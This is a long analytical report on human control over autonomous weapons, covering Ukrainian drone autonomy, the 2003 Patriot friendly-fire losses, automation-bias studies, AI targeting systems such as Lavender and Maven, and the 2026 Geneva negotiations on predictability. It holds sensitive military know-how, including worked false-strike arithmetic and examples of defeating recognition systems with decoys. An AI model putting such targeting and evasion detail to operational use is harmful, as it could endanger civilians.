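Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that operators often lose the signal before their drones hit. Russian jamming is one cause, and steep dives can also break a drone's connection to the Starlink satellites. If a drone needs a person's approval in its last seconds and the link fails then, it cannot complete its attack.

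Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock. The operator marks an object in the camera image, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if the link to the operator fails. A person has still chosen the target, so the attack would fall outside the characterisation in the September 2026 elements. But once the link has failed, the operator can't call the drone off if a bus pulls up beside the target.

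Some drones also search for targets after losing contact. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it looks for a target on its own. The expert considered complete autonomy too risky because an error during a 200 km flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

A few reports describe attacks without any operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones with no communications link found and attacked Russian soldiers. According to an account of his interview with New Scientist, this was an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and Ukraine has not widely adopted the technology. People later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers in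 the area, but this is little evidence of how the drones chose among possible targets.

In July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reported that investigators believed people had sent it to the general area and that it then picked a target itself, most likely propane tanks. They found an onboard computer in the wreckage but no communication antenna. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone, but weaker evidence of how it selected its target. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

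Another reason for Ukraine to automate is that it has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants one operator to handle several drones. Its defence ministry says developers have automated up to 95% of the process of intercepting an enemy drone, so the operator only has to identify the target.

### Eight proposals a minute

Saving labour in this way can leave too little time for the decisions that remain. Suppose a system proposes eight targets a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one, so the operator can check only half of them. If the rest are queued, the backlog will reach 120 after half an hour, and a new proposal will then wait another half an hour to be checked. A mobile radar may have moved by then.

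Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong, a full check catches every mistake, and a check half as long catches half of them. The system makes 480 proposals an hour, so 24 are wrong.

| What the unit does | Strikes approved per hour | Wrong strikes among them |
|---|---|---|
| One operator checks half and rejects the rest | 228 | 0 |
| One operator checks half and approves the rest unseen | 468 | 12 |
| One operator spends 7.5 seconds on each | 468 | 12 |
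| Two operators check everything | 456 | 0 |

If a system proposes eight strikes a minute and the operator has time to examine only four, approving the other four unseen does as much harm as rushing all eight. If the operator rushes, though, the unit could truthfully say that a person had looked at every target. Two operators could examine every proposal only if they never paused, so a real unit would need more. A veto, under which the system launches each strike unless someone objects, would not help because the operator would still have time to examine only four a minute.

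### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, operators supervising Patriot had almost nothing to do for long periods. Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

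In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile system as an engineering psychologist. He writes that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to handle each step of an engagement.

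On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, which crews were allowed to shoot at in self-defence. About ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed the pilot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

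The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found a complex chain of failures but often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and Patriot batteries had little information from other units. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this approach would be needed under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

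When so many friendly aircraft are flying, even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous. The units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine missiles besides those two aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. An operator who had watched the software correctly ignore thousands of aircraft would have had good reason to trust it, but could not have told from this how often it was wrong when it recommended firing.

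After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check without leaving automatic mode. They kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. By Hawley's account, this failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and the battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

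An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it found he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Its two findings are hard to reconcile, because someone trained to follow a drill is unlikely to abandon it in the few seconds an interceptor takes to reach its target.

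The Army's air-defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at monitoring a machine for long uneventful periods, and that when something goes wrong they need time to understand it before they can intervene. He concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

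The Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests.

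The shootdowns do not show that a person should have approved every launch. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements against incoming missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there was often too little time to request authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

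### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether partly hidden aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each answer. They had five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most rounds, an adviser gave a randomly right or wrong opinion after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

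Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

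*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separately measured how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice for themselves, the cadets made this mistake 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

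The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training, while the civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases. This suggests that people can learn to trust a system about as much as it deserves, but the cadets may also have differed from the civilians because of who gets into West Point or because they took the test three years later.

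Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that this was the more common error. The figure probably exaggerates distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

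Rejecting a machine's correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. A robot then disagreed with some answers at random, and participants reversed their identifications even though the disagreement was uninformative. The robot's physical presence made no difference compared with showing it on a screen. Participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

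None of these studies reproduced the conditions in a Patriot control station. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, with no time to grow bored, and their adviser was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a month of correct alerts may therefore be more inclined to accept a wrong one than the cadets were. Kahn and colleagues also point out that armed forces can order people to trust an algorithm too much. Tests of individual operators would not detect this organisational failure.

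### What a formal approval achieves

The use of software that only proposes targets shows how much human approval can achieve when there are many targets to check. The best-known case is Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that human checks took 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

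The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports that decisions were made in seconds were probably wrong. They believe the strikes reflected how much certainty commanders required under their rules of engagement.

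Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without public records of the approvals. If the officers' account is accurate, people approved the strikes but did little to prevent mistakes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important human decision came earlier, when people chose how much uncertainty to accept. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would not have fixed either problem. It would be more useful to know how long approvers took, what evidence they saw and how often they refused. For example, if one proposal in 20 is wrong but approvers reject only one in 500, they miss at least 96% of the errors.

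American forces also use software that proposes targets on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command claimed to have hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, since many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets weeks ahead. If each target needed half an hour of one person's attention on the day, 21 people working around the clock could have reviewed 1,000. The software might create more time for that review if it were used to speed up clerical work, but using it to cut staff would remove that time.

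### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce the change. Bloomberg News obtained the unclassified but non-public document and described it in a report carried by NDTV. According to the report, the doctrine says that a human in the loop now initiates actions, but that practice is expected to move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

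Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine mostly concerns the future. But the official's statement does not define a critical decision, and its claim about AI is consistent with Patriot's automatic mode only if that mode does not count as AI. The reported passages of the doctrine are also vague, since an AI that "initiates actions" might launch a missile or only send a drone to take another picture.

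The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says using AI requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 since then.

### Override, approval and machine speed

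Militaries and their critics agree on much of what a supervisor needs. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. The ICRC has also called for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias, and the May 2025 draft of the Geneva text also asked for measures against it.

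In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's own guidelines already included monitoring.

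The parties disagree about whether a person must approve each strike. The directive does not require it, despite the Pentagon official's assurance. Campaigners want a stronger human role but have not always said that this means approving each strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) does not specify whether someone must approve every strike by the weapons the coalition would still allow. Requiring approval for every strike would rule out the automatic mode of a ship's close-in gun, and experience with Patriot suggests that it could also leave troops exposed to ballistic missiles.

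They also disagree about whether a veto is enough when a weapon acts faster than people can. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers the last 20 km to a ship in about 22 seconds. The directive still exempts defences against such missiles from its senior review, as long as they target objects and not people. Hawley's findings cast doubt on how much the supervisor adds in those seconds, although he too accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who had to control each shot.

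In practice, the supervisor of a fast defensive weapon has more control over when automatic mode is on than over individual shots. A ship's captain can turn automatic mode on when an attack is likely and off when a friendly helicopter approaches. In Iraq, Patriot crews could perhaps have stayed in semi-automatic mode until another sensor confirmed a missile launch, though poor communications between units would have made this difficult. This sort of supervision works best when few civilians or friendly aircraft are nearby and the danger lasts only minutes.

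The eight radar-hunting munitions have to operate for two hours over an area that includes a village. If all of them dived at about the same time, an operator who needed 15 seconds to check each one could check only one before they struck. The crew could launch them at intervals, or have each one wait for permission to dive, but the enemy would then have longer to shoot at the aircraft the munitions are supposed to protect.

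## Predictability: what can be known about a weapon's behaviour

If nobody has time to check the munitions once they start to dive, the crew has to know before launch how the weapons are likely to behave. Few delegations in Geneva would dispute that. Ukraine told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that any responsible user of these weapons "must necessarily be interested in reliability and predictability", according to the United Nations transcript. Two days later the group adopted a text that contained neither word. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped explainability and traceability. One difficulty was that a weapon can have any one of these properties without the others.

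### Properties that come apart

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its function under stated conditions. If the radar hunters consistently hit nine out of ten radars on a test range, they are 90% reliable on that range. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a weapon will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds. Technical predictability is, roughly, how closely a system's performance matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its actions in a particular deployment, which also depends on the surroundings, the enemy and how long the system runs. Legally, it also matters what a strike will do to whoever is nearby.

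An unreliable weapon can be quite predictable. If a crew knows that three in ten warheads are duds, it cannot tell which ones will fail, but it can expect about seven explosions from ten munitions and plan for that. A perfectly reliable munition may still have unpredictable effects. It will attack any radar that matches its target library, whether the radar stands on a bare hill or next to 200 refugees, and the crew may not know in advance where the radar will be.

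The radar hunters' computer is also technically predictable. The same pulse produces the same result every time, so engineers can work out the response to any signal they are given. This helps the crew less than one might expect, because the engineers cannot tell them which signals the munitions will meet in the box.

Explainability concerns why a system did what it did. After a strike on a civilian weather radar, engineers might replay the recorded signal and find that an echo from a cliff had distorted the pulses just enough to pass the threshold. That would fully explain a strike nobody had foreseen. Conversely, software that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs might be right 99 times in 100 on a particular training ground, so people there could predict its answers well without knowing which features it used. But if the software had been relying on the mud around the tracks,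 its accuracy there would be a poor guide to its accuracy in snow.

In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate gave the expert group the fullest argument for keeping all four terms. The draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can only do this if they can anticipate its behaviour, and the judgement means little unless the weapon then behaves consistently. Traceability and explainability matter later, when investigators have to establish what happened and who was responsible. The United Kingdom cautioned in the same transcript that engineers use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, not for tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. A weapon could therefore be fully traceable in the engineers' sense even if nobody knew who had ordered the attack.

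### Where the surprises come from

Even simple software can fail in conditions its designers did not expect. Patriot's designers expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile arrived. The battery did not engage the missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error. The system counted time in tenths of a second, which its computer could not store exactly, and after 100 hours its clock was off by about a third of a second. As a result, it searched for the Scud nearly 700 metres from the right place.

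This error was systematic, and anyone who had done the arithmetic for a 100-hour run could have predicted it. Israel had sent the Army data on the drift two weeks before the strike, but the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the day after.

Software that learns from examples adds another difficulty, because its response to unfamiliar objects is hard to predict. Engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. This settles how it responds to objects like those in the pictures, but the software will also label objects unlike them. If its only labels are "tank", "truck" and "car", it will choose one of them for a combine harvester unless engineers have given it a way to decline, and it may report high confidence in the choice.

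Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem in 2019. They collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The more accurate classifiers lost less, which suggests that better software helps. But the new photographs were ordinary pictures from the same kind of source as the originals. A town after a week of shelling may differ far more from the pictures a weapon's software was trained on.

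Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that testers could not reliably assess more complex ones this way. The Dhahran failure suggests that this distinction is less clear, since Patriot's clock was deterministic and still surprised its users. Complexity does make testing harder, because a tester can try every signal in a library of a few hundred but cannot list every picture a camera might take.

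An enemy will look for inputs that fool a weapon's recognition system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days teaching a detection system to recognise Marines. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. For weapons that hunt radars, the equivalent would be a cheap transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar. A false-match rate from a test covers only the objects the testers included, but an enemy can keep trying inputs until one works and then use it everywhere.

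If several munitions sent together share what they detect, one munition's mistake can draw in the rest. Engineers could require two munitions to match the same object to a target before either attacks. If each wrongly matches one object in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly match the same object only once in a million. But if both carry the same faulty library, the second will repeat the first one's mistake and the rate will stay at one in 1,000. Opposing armies' weapons may also react to each other, and neither army can test its own weapons against software it has never seen.

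A weapon may change after it enters service. An update can fix a clock, but it can also add new radars to the library, and these may resemble civilian transmitters that the old entries did not. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation raised this point and wanted users to receive new training and technical support when AI systems change. A weapon that learned during a mission would be even harder to predict, because no one would have tested the changed version.

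Published figures from the war in Ukraine are mostly about reliability. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, and they mainly concern drones whose operators choose the target. They therefore show little about how often a drone searching on its own would attack the wrong thing. Armies and manufacturers do not usually publish that rate.

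### Five radars and 200 other transmitters

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much. Suppose the 100 square kilometres of the box contain five enemy radars and 200 civilian objects that give off broadly similar signals, such as boats with navigation radars in a harbour. The munitions detect 90% of the enemy radars and wrongly match 0.1% of the civilian objects.

On average, the munitions will hit 4.5 enemy radars and 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 civilian objects that the computer has mistaken for enemy radars. The chance that they spare all 200 civilian objects is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one wrongful strike.

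If the air force is less sure where the radars are, it might draw a box of 1,000 square kilometres. This box still contains five enemy radars, but it also contains 2,000 similar civilian objects. The munitions would make two wrongful strikes on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%. About one strike in 24 would be wrongful in the smaller box, compared with nearly one in three in the larger one. The manufacturer could truthfully quote the same error rate for both missions, because the munition is the same.

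The calculation assumes that the crew has enough munitions to strike every object the munitions match. A crew with eight would run out in about one mission in ten in the larger box. The calculation also assumes that the munitions cover the whole area and that 0.1% is the chance of a false match for each object over the entire mission. If 0.1% were instead the chance each time a munition examined an object, and all eight examined every object once, there would be 1,600 opportunities for error in the smaller box. The crew should then expect 1.6 wrongful strikes, with an 80% chance of at least one. The figures leave out civilians near a genuine radar, who would be at risk even if the match were correct.

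The weakest assumption is that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one boat doesn't affect the next. Boats often carry the same model of radar. Suppose the 200 boats use ten models, 20 boats each, and each model has a 0.1% chance of being one the computer always mistakes for an enemy radar. The average is still 0.2 wrongful strikes, before allowing for the limited number of munitions. The chance of at least one wrongful strike falls from 18% to about 1%, but if one happens, the computer would misidentify all 20 boats with that model, and the munitions could keep hitting them until the boats or the munitions ran out.

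Experience would also be a poorer guide. If errors were independent, an air force that flew 100 such missions could expect about 20 wrongful strikes and would learn the error rate, but only through terrible harm. If the errors came from a flaw in the library, the air force would probably see none and might conclude that the weapon was safe. But if one of the ten models did match, the same mistake would recur on every mission until somebody found it.

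The test that produced the 0.1% figure may have left out a model. If 20 boats carried that model and it always matched, wrongful strikes would be almost certain, even though the figure was accurate for every object tested. Testing more of the same objects would not reveal the problem, and even confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of trials.

### The rule on effects that users cannot anticipate

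The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This rule became paragraph 32 of the group's report and appears to have stayed in the text through the last week of negotiations. Hours before adoption, Turkey's delegate listed paragraph 32 among those that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. Two days earlier, Russia had asked to replace the draft's "it is prohibited" with "must not be used". Human Rights Watch does not mention the rule among the provisions that the group deleted. Whether the word "anticipated" stayed is less certain, because Israel had pressed for its removal.

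According to the United Nations transcript, Israel objected that referring to anticipating a weapon's effects created a new legal standard. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, but it does not mention anticipating those effects. Israel accepted that attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected damage from the information reasonably available. However, it said that unexpected things often happen in battle, and that a rule allowing a weapon to be used only if its effects were foreseen would be impossible to follow. The United States also opposed a new prohibition, saying that existing ones already covered the matter, though it could work with the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects.

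Austria replied that the rule fully reflected existing law and had long been in the text, and that no delegation had questioned it before. The ICRC reads the rule, together with the draft's requirements on predictability, as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Israel is right that nobody can foresee everything that a weapon, even an artillery shell, will do. But the December wording asked only for as much anticipation as humanitarian law requires, not certainty. The two positions would differ in practice when little information is available about a weapon, such as a drone with newly trained software that has never flown over a town. On Israel's reading, a commander who had made reasonable efforts to find out what the drone would do could apparently attack on a best guess. If users must be able to anticipate the effects, they cannot use the drone until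 more is known about it.

How precisely they must anticipate the effects is a separate question. The crew in the harbour example cannot tell which boat will be hit, but it can say that two wrongful strikes are likely in the larger box, so statistically it has anticipated the effects very well. That would hardly make the attack lawful. The commander would have to count the expected deaths on the boats in the proportionality assessment and take feasible precautions to prevent them, and it would be hard to argue that an attack in which nearly a third of the strikes hit civilian objects was properly directed at the enemy. Over empty sea, the crew might have no idea which of several enemy ships the munitions would hit, but every possible result could be acceptable.

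The phrase "in the circumstances of their use" therefore applies the rule to an individual attack rather than to a model of weapon. The same munitions could comply with it over the sea but not over the harbour.

### From four terms to "can be understood"

The December draft left out the provisions on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation wanted previously agreed language on them restored. The provisions were back by July. According to the ICRC, the July draft called for the weapons' identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". In August the chair proposed deleting "adequately" because it was ambiguous, and extending predictability to the weapon's effects. Delegations debated this version on 2 September. The table sets out some of their positions,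 taken from that day's two United Nations transcripts.

| Delegation | Reliable | Predictable | Explainable and traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Belgium | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Keep | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Preferred "explainable" alone |
| India | Keep, with a qualifier | Keep, with a qualifier | Reservations about both |
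| Israel | Keep, with a qualifier | Keep for functions, not for effects | Delete |
| United States | Keep as something that tests assess | Omitted from its proposal | Omitted from its proposal |
| China | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Russia | No objection | Only with a definition | Only with a definition |

The critics' main complaint was that the terms had no agreed meaning. India said it did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would mean for the design of a weapon. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability as an aim but said it had no unified technical or legal definition. Ireland, by contrast, thought the concepts were well known across several disciplines. The United Kingdom took a middle position, saying that they were common technical terms without a distinct legal meaning.

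The US Department of Defense had already included "traceable" and "reliable" among its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO, to which the United States and Turkey both belong, included explainability, traceability and reliability in its own principles the following year. US Directive 3000.09 also requires tests to give sufficient confidence that weapons will function as anticipated against enemies who adapt. The United States evidently sees some value in foreseeable behaviour, but in Geneva it resisted wording that might turn good engineering practice into a legal duty. It said that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon.

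According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair kept the four terms and tried to answer the complaint by explaining what each one required in context. The adopted text omits all four, including "reliable", which every delegation in the table could have accepted in some form.

The wording that replaced them is much looser. When the chair presented the report a week later, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. The United States had proposed "can be understood" on 2 September. The December draft had asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", but the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure.

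He has a point, since no government can guarantee what an officer understands. But the change matters to the crew in the example, because a manual locked in the manufacturer's office would make the munitions' behaviour capable of being understood even if nobody who launched them had read it. The adopted measures on guidance and training may narrow this gap if armies take them seriously.

### How much is enough, and who decides

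Armies have their own reasons to want few false matches. A munition that attacks a fishing boat cannot be used against a radar, and in the larger box the crew would waste two of its eight munitions on average. A munition might also attack a friendly radar. Up to a point, then, a commander and a humanitarian organisation would ask the engineers for the same improvements.

Military and civil-society positions differ on how strict the matching threshold should be. For example, a stricter setting might cut false matches from 0.1% to 0.02% but also cut detection from 90% to 70%, because some genuine radar signals would no longer match closely enough.

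| Threshold and box | Enemy radars hit, on average | Wrongful strikes expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 square kilometres | 4.5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Stricter, 100 square kilometres | 3.5 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Original, 1,000 square kilometres | 4.5 | 2 | 86% |
| Stricter, 1,000 square kilometres | 3.5 | 0.4 | 33% |

The stricter setting prevents four-fifths of the wrongful strikes. It also reduces the chance of hitting all five radars from 59% to 17%, and pilots may die because some radars survive. Engineers can describe this trade-off but cannot say which setting is right, and existing law sets no numerical threshold for deciding.

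This is why so much of the Geneva debate was about the word "adequately". Turkey said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that without a qualifier the paragraph might be read as requiring a guarantee that is impossible for any complex system, even one with a human operator. France said that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary for weapons with machine learning. Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. They were probably right, but somebody then has to decide what is adequate. China wanted to leave this decision to each state and warned against interfering in domestic affairs, a position close to Russia's on human control.

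States have occasionally agreed on numerical limits for how often a weapon may fail. Ireland reminded the group that Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on landmines under the same convention, contains engineering standards that go beyond the general law. Its technical annex allows no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined the protocol.

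The precedent shows that armed forces can accept a numerical limit, but it would be hard to copy. A mine's timer works in much the same way wherever the mine lands, while the harm from false matches depends on what else is in the area. A treaty limit of one false match per 1,000 objects would have permitted both the 18% mission and the 86% one. A limit on the expected number of wrongful strikes per mission would distinguish between them, but applying it would depend on the crew's count of civilian transmitters, which another government could rarely check.

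Secrecy makes outside checks harder still. The crew needs to predict how the munitions will behave, but the air force does not want the enemy to predict it. Anyone who knew the threshold and the library could build a better decoy, or alter a radar's pulses just enough to escape. The air force therefore has good reason not to publish the threshold or the library, but little reason to keep them from the commander or from lawyers and testers with security clearance.

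Participants disagree on whether unpredictable weapons need a separate ban. Nobody in these talks defends a weapon that can never be used lawfully, and the United Nations General Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that any such weapon must not be used. The United States therefore considers a separate prohibition redundant. As Turkey reads "must", paragraph 32 adds nothing to existing obligations. The ICRC wants a specific ban, as did one delegation at the January consultation. Ireland argued more generally that humanitarian law sets a minimum that further rules can exceed.

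The existing rule applies to each attack separately and relies first on the judgement of the armed force that wants to attack. A government could develop a weapon that nobody understood, buy thousands and sell some abroad before anyone had to decide whether a particular use was lawful. A specific ban could require a decision earlier. Its weakness is that few weapons are unpredictable everywhere. The radar-hunting weapons have a fixed library and fixed matching rules, and banning them outright because they would be dangerous over a harbour would also rule out their use over empty sea, where they might endanger almost no civilians.

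The case for a ban is stronger for weapons that keep learning how to select targets during a mission. Because their behaviour keeps changing, no one can measure an error rate that will apply to the next strike. Inspectors could also recognise such a weapon from its design, without having to guess where an army might use it.

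## Testing, legal review and approval before fielding

A crew can rely on a false-match rate only if someone measured it properly before the munitions arrived. Armed forces almost always measure it themselves, and the government that wants the weapon also decides whether the result is good enough. The American procedure is fairly easy for outsiders to follow because Directive 3000.09 is public. It combines testing, a legal review and, for some weapons, approval by very senior officials.

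### From design to fielding in the United States

If the US Air Force wanted to develop the radar hunters, its staff would first have to work out whether the weapon needed senior review, which means approval by three of the Pentagon's highest officials. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons because an operator has selected their targets. It also exempts weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and two defensive uses of autonomous weapons: protecting a base or crewed ship against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, and protecting uncrewed vehicles on operations. In both defensive uses, an operator must supervise the weapon, and it must target equipment, not people. A ship's close-in gun qualifies for this exemption. The radar hunters would need senior review because they go out looking for targets.

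These exemptions depend on intended use, so a drone with software that can choose targets needs no senior review if the department intends operators to choose every target. Commanders need approval to use it differently, but a unit might only have to change a setting to let the drone choose targets itself.

The 2023 rewrite widened the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a news site, that the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles relied heavily on the word "defending". He said a supply robot with an automatic cannon might wander near enemy tanks and then fight them. The wording supports his concern, because the exemption for bases and crewed ships covers only the interception of sudden or massed attacks, while the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

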